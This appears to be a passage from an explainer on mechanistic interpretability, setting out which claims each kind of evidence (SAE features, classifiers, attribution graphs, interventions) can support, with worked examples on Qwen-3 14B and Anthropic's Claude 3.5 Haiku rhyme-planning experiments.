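The table returns to the question of why Qwen-3 14B writes "an" after a description of an accountant. Each row gives one kind of evidence and the strongest sentence it supports.

| Evidence | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|
| The passages on which a feature fires most strongly | "The SAE has a feature that fires on mentions of accountants." |
| Tests on new text, including mentions of accountants on which the feature might stay silent | "The SAE has a feature that reliably detects mentions of accountants." |
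| A classifier that detects accountants in new text from the original activations | "The model's activations contain information about accountants." |
| A path in an attribution graph | "In the local replacement model for this prompt, the *accountant* feature promotes 'an'." |
| Removing the feature's contribution from the original model makes "an" less likely, while removing random features of similar size does not | "On this prompt, this direction in the model's activations promotes 'an'." |
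| Restoring an intermediate step in the original model undoes much of that effect | "On this prompt, part of the effect passes through this step." |
| The intervention results hold on new prompts and with a second transcoder, and changing everything outside the path has little effect | "On prompts like these, the model chooses 'an' by means of its information about accountants." |

An attribution graph alone never supports a claim about the original model, however high its replacement and completeness scores. A classifier can support a claim without an SAE or transcoder, but only a claim about what the activations contain. Even the strongest claim in the table is limited to "prompts like these", because experiments on prompts about accountants can't show how the model chooses articles in general.

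By this standard, the passages shown in OpenAI's announcement support claims about what the SAE's features fire on. The Texas experiment supports the claim that part of Haiku's answer passes through a representation of the state. The claim that Haiku does this "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" would require evidence that the shortcut contributes little, for example from an experiment that blocks the shortcut and leaves the Texas step intact.

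### One claim rewritten

Anthropic's sentence about planning can be rewritten using the numbers in the two technical papers. The original reads: "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". A more accurate version would be:

Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems, using a transcoder with a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In about half of the poems, the researchers found features for possible rhyming words at the line break, before the model had begun the next line. In a test on 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" to the original model at that point made the next line end with that word in 70% of cases.

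The wording changes from "will" to "about half", the share of poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words. They don't know whether Haiku failed to plan in the other poems or the transcoder lacked features for the planned words, so this share is not an estimate of how often Haiku plans. The transcoder's reconstruction error makes missing features a serious possibility.

The 70% is the most valuable number in the passage because it comes from the original model. If the researchers tried both words on every poem, it represents 35 successes in 50 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true rate is plausibly between about 56% and 81%. A fuller account would also include the strength of the intervention and the success rate for random features.

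Adding a word's features shows that Haiku can use a planned ending, but not that it had formed a plan itself. Other tests, on a poem about a hungry rabbit, address whether it had. When the researchers suppressed the naturally active "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and changed some of the words leading up to it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added "green" at one token at a time, the ending changed only when they added it at the line break. If the features simply pushed the model toward a word, adding them at other tokens should have worked too.

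The rewritten claim is too long for a headline, but a headline could say "Claude sometimes prepares a rhyme before it writes the line." The evidence supports that wording, and it is about as short as Anthropic's version.
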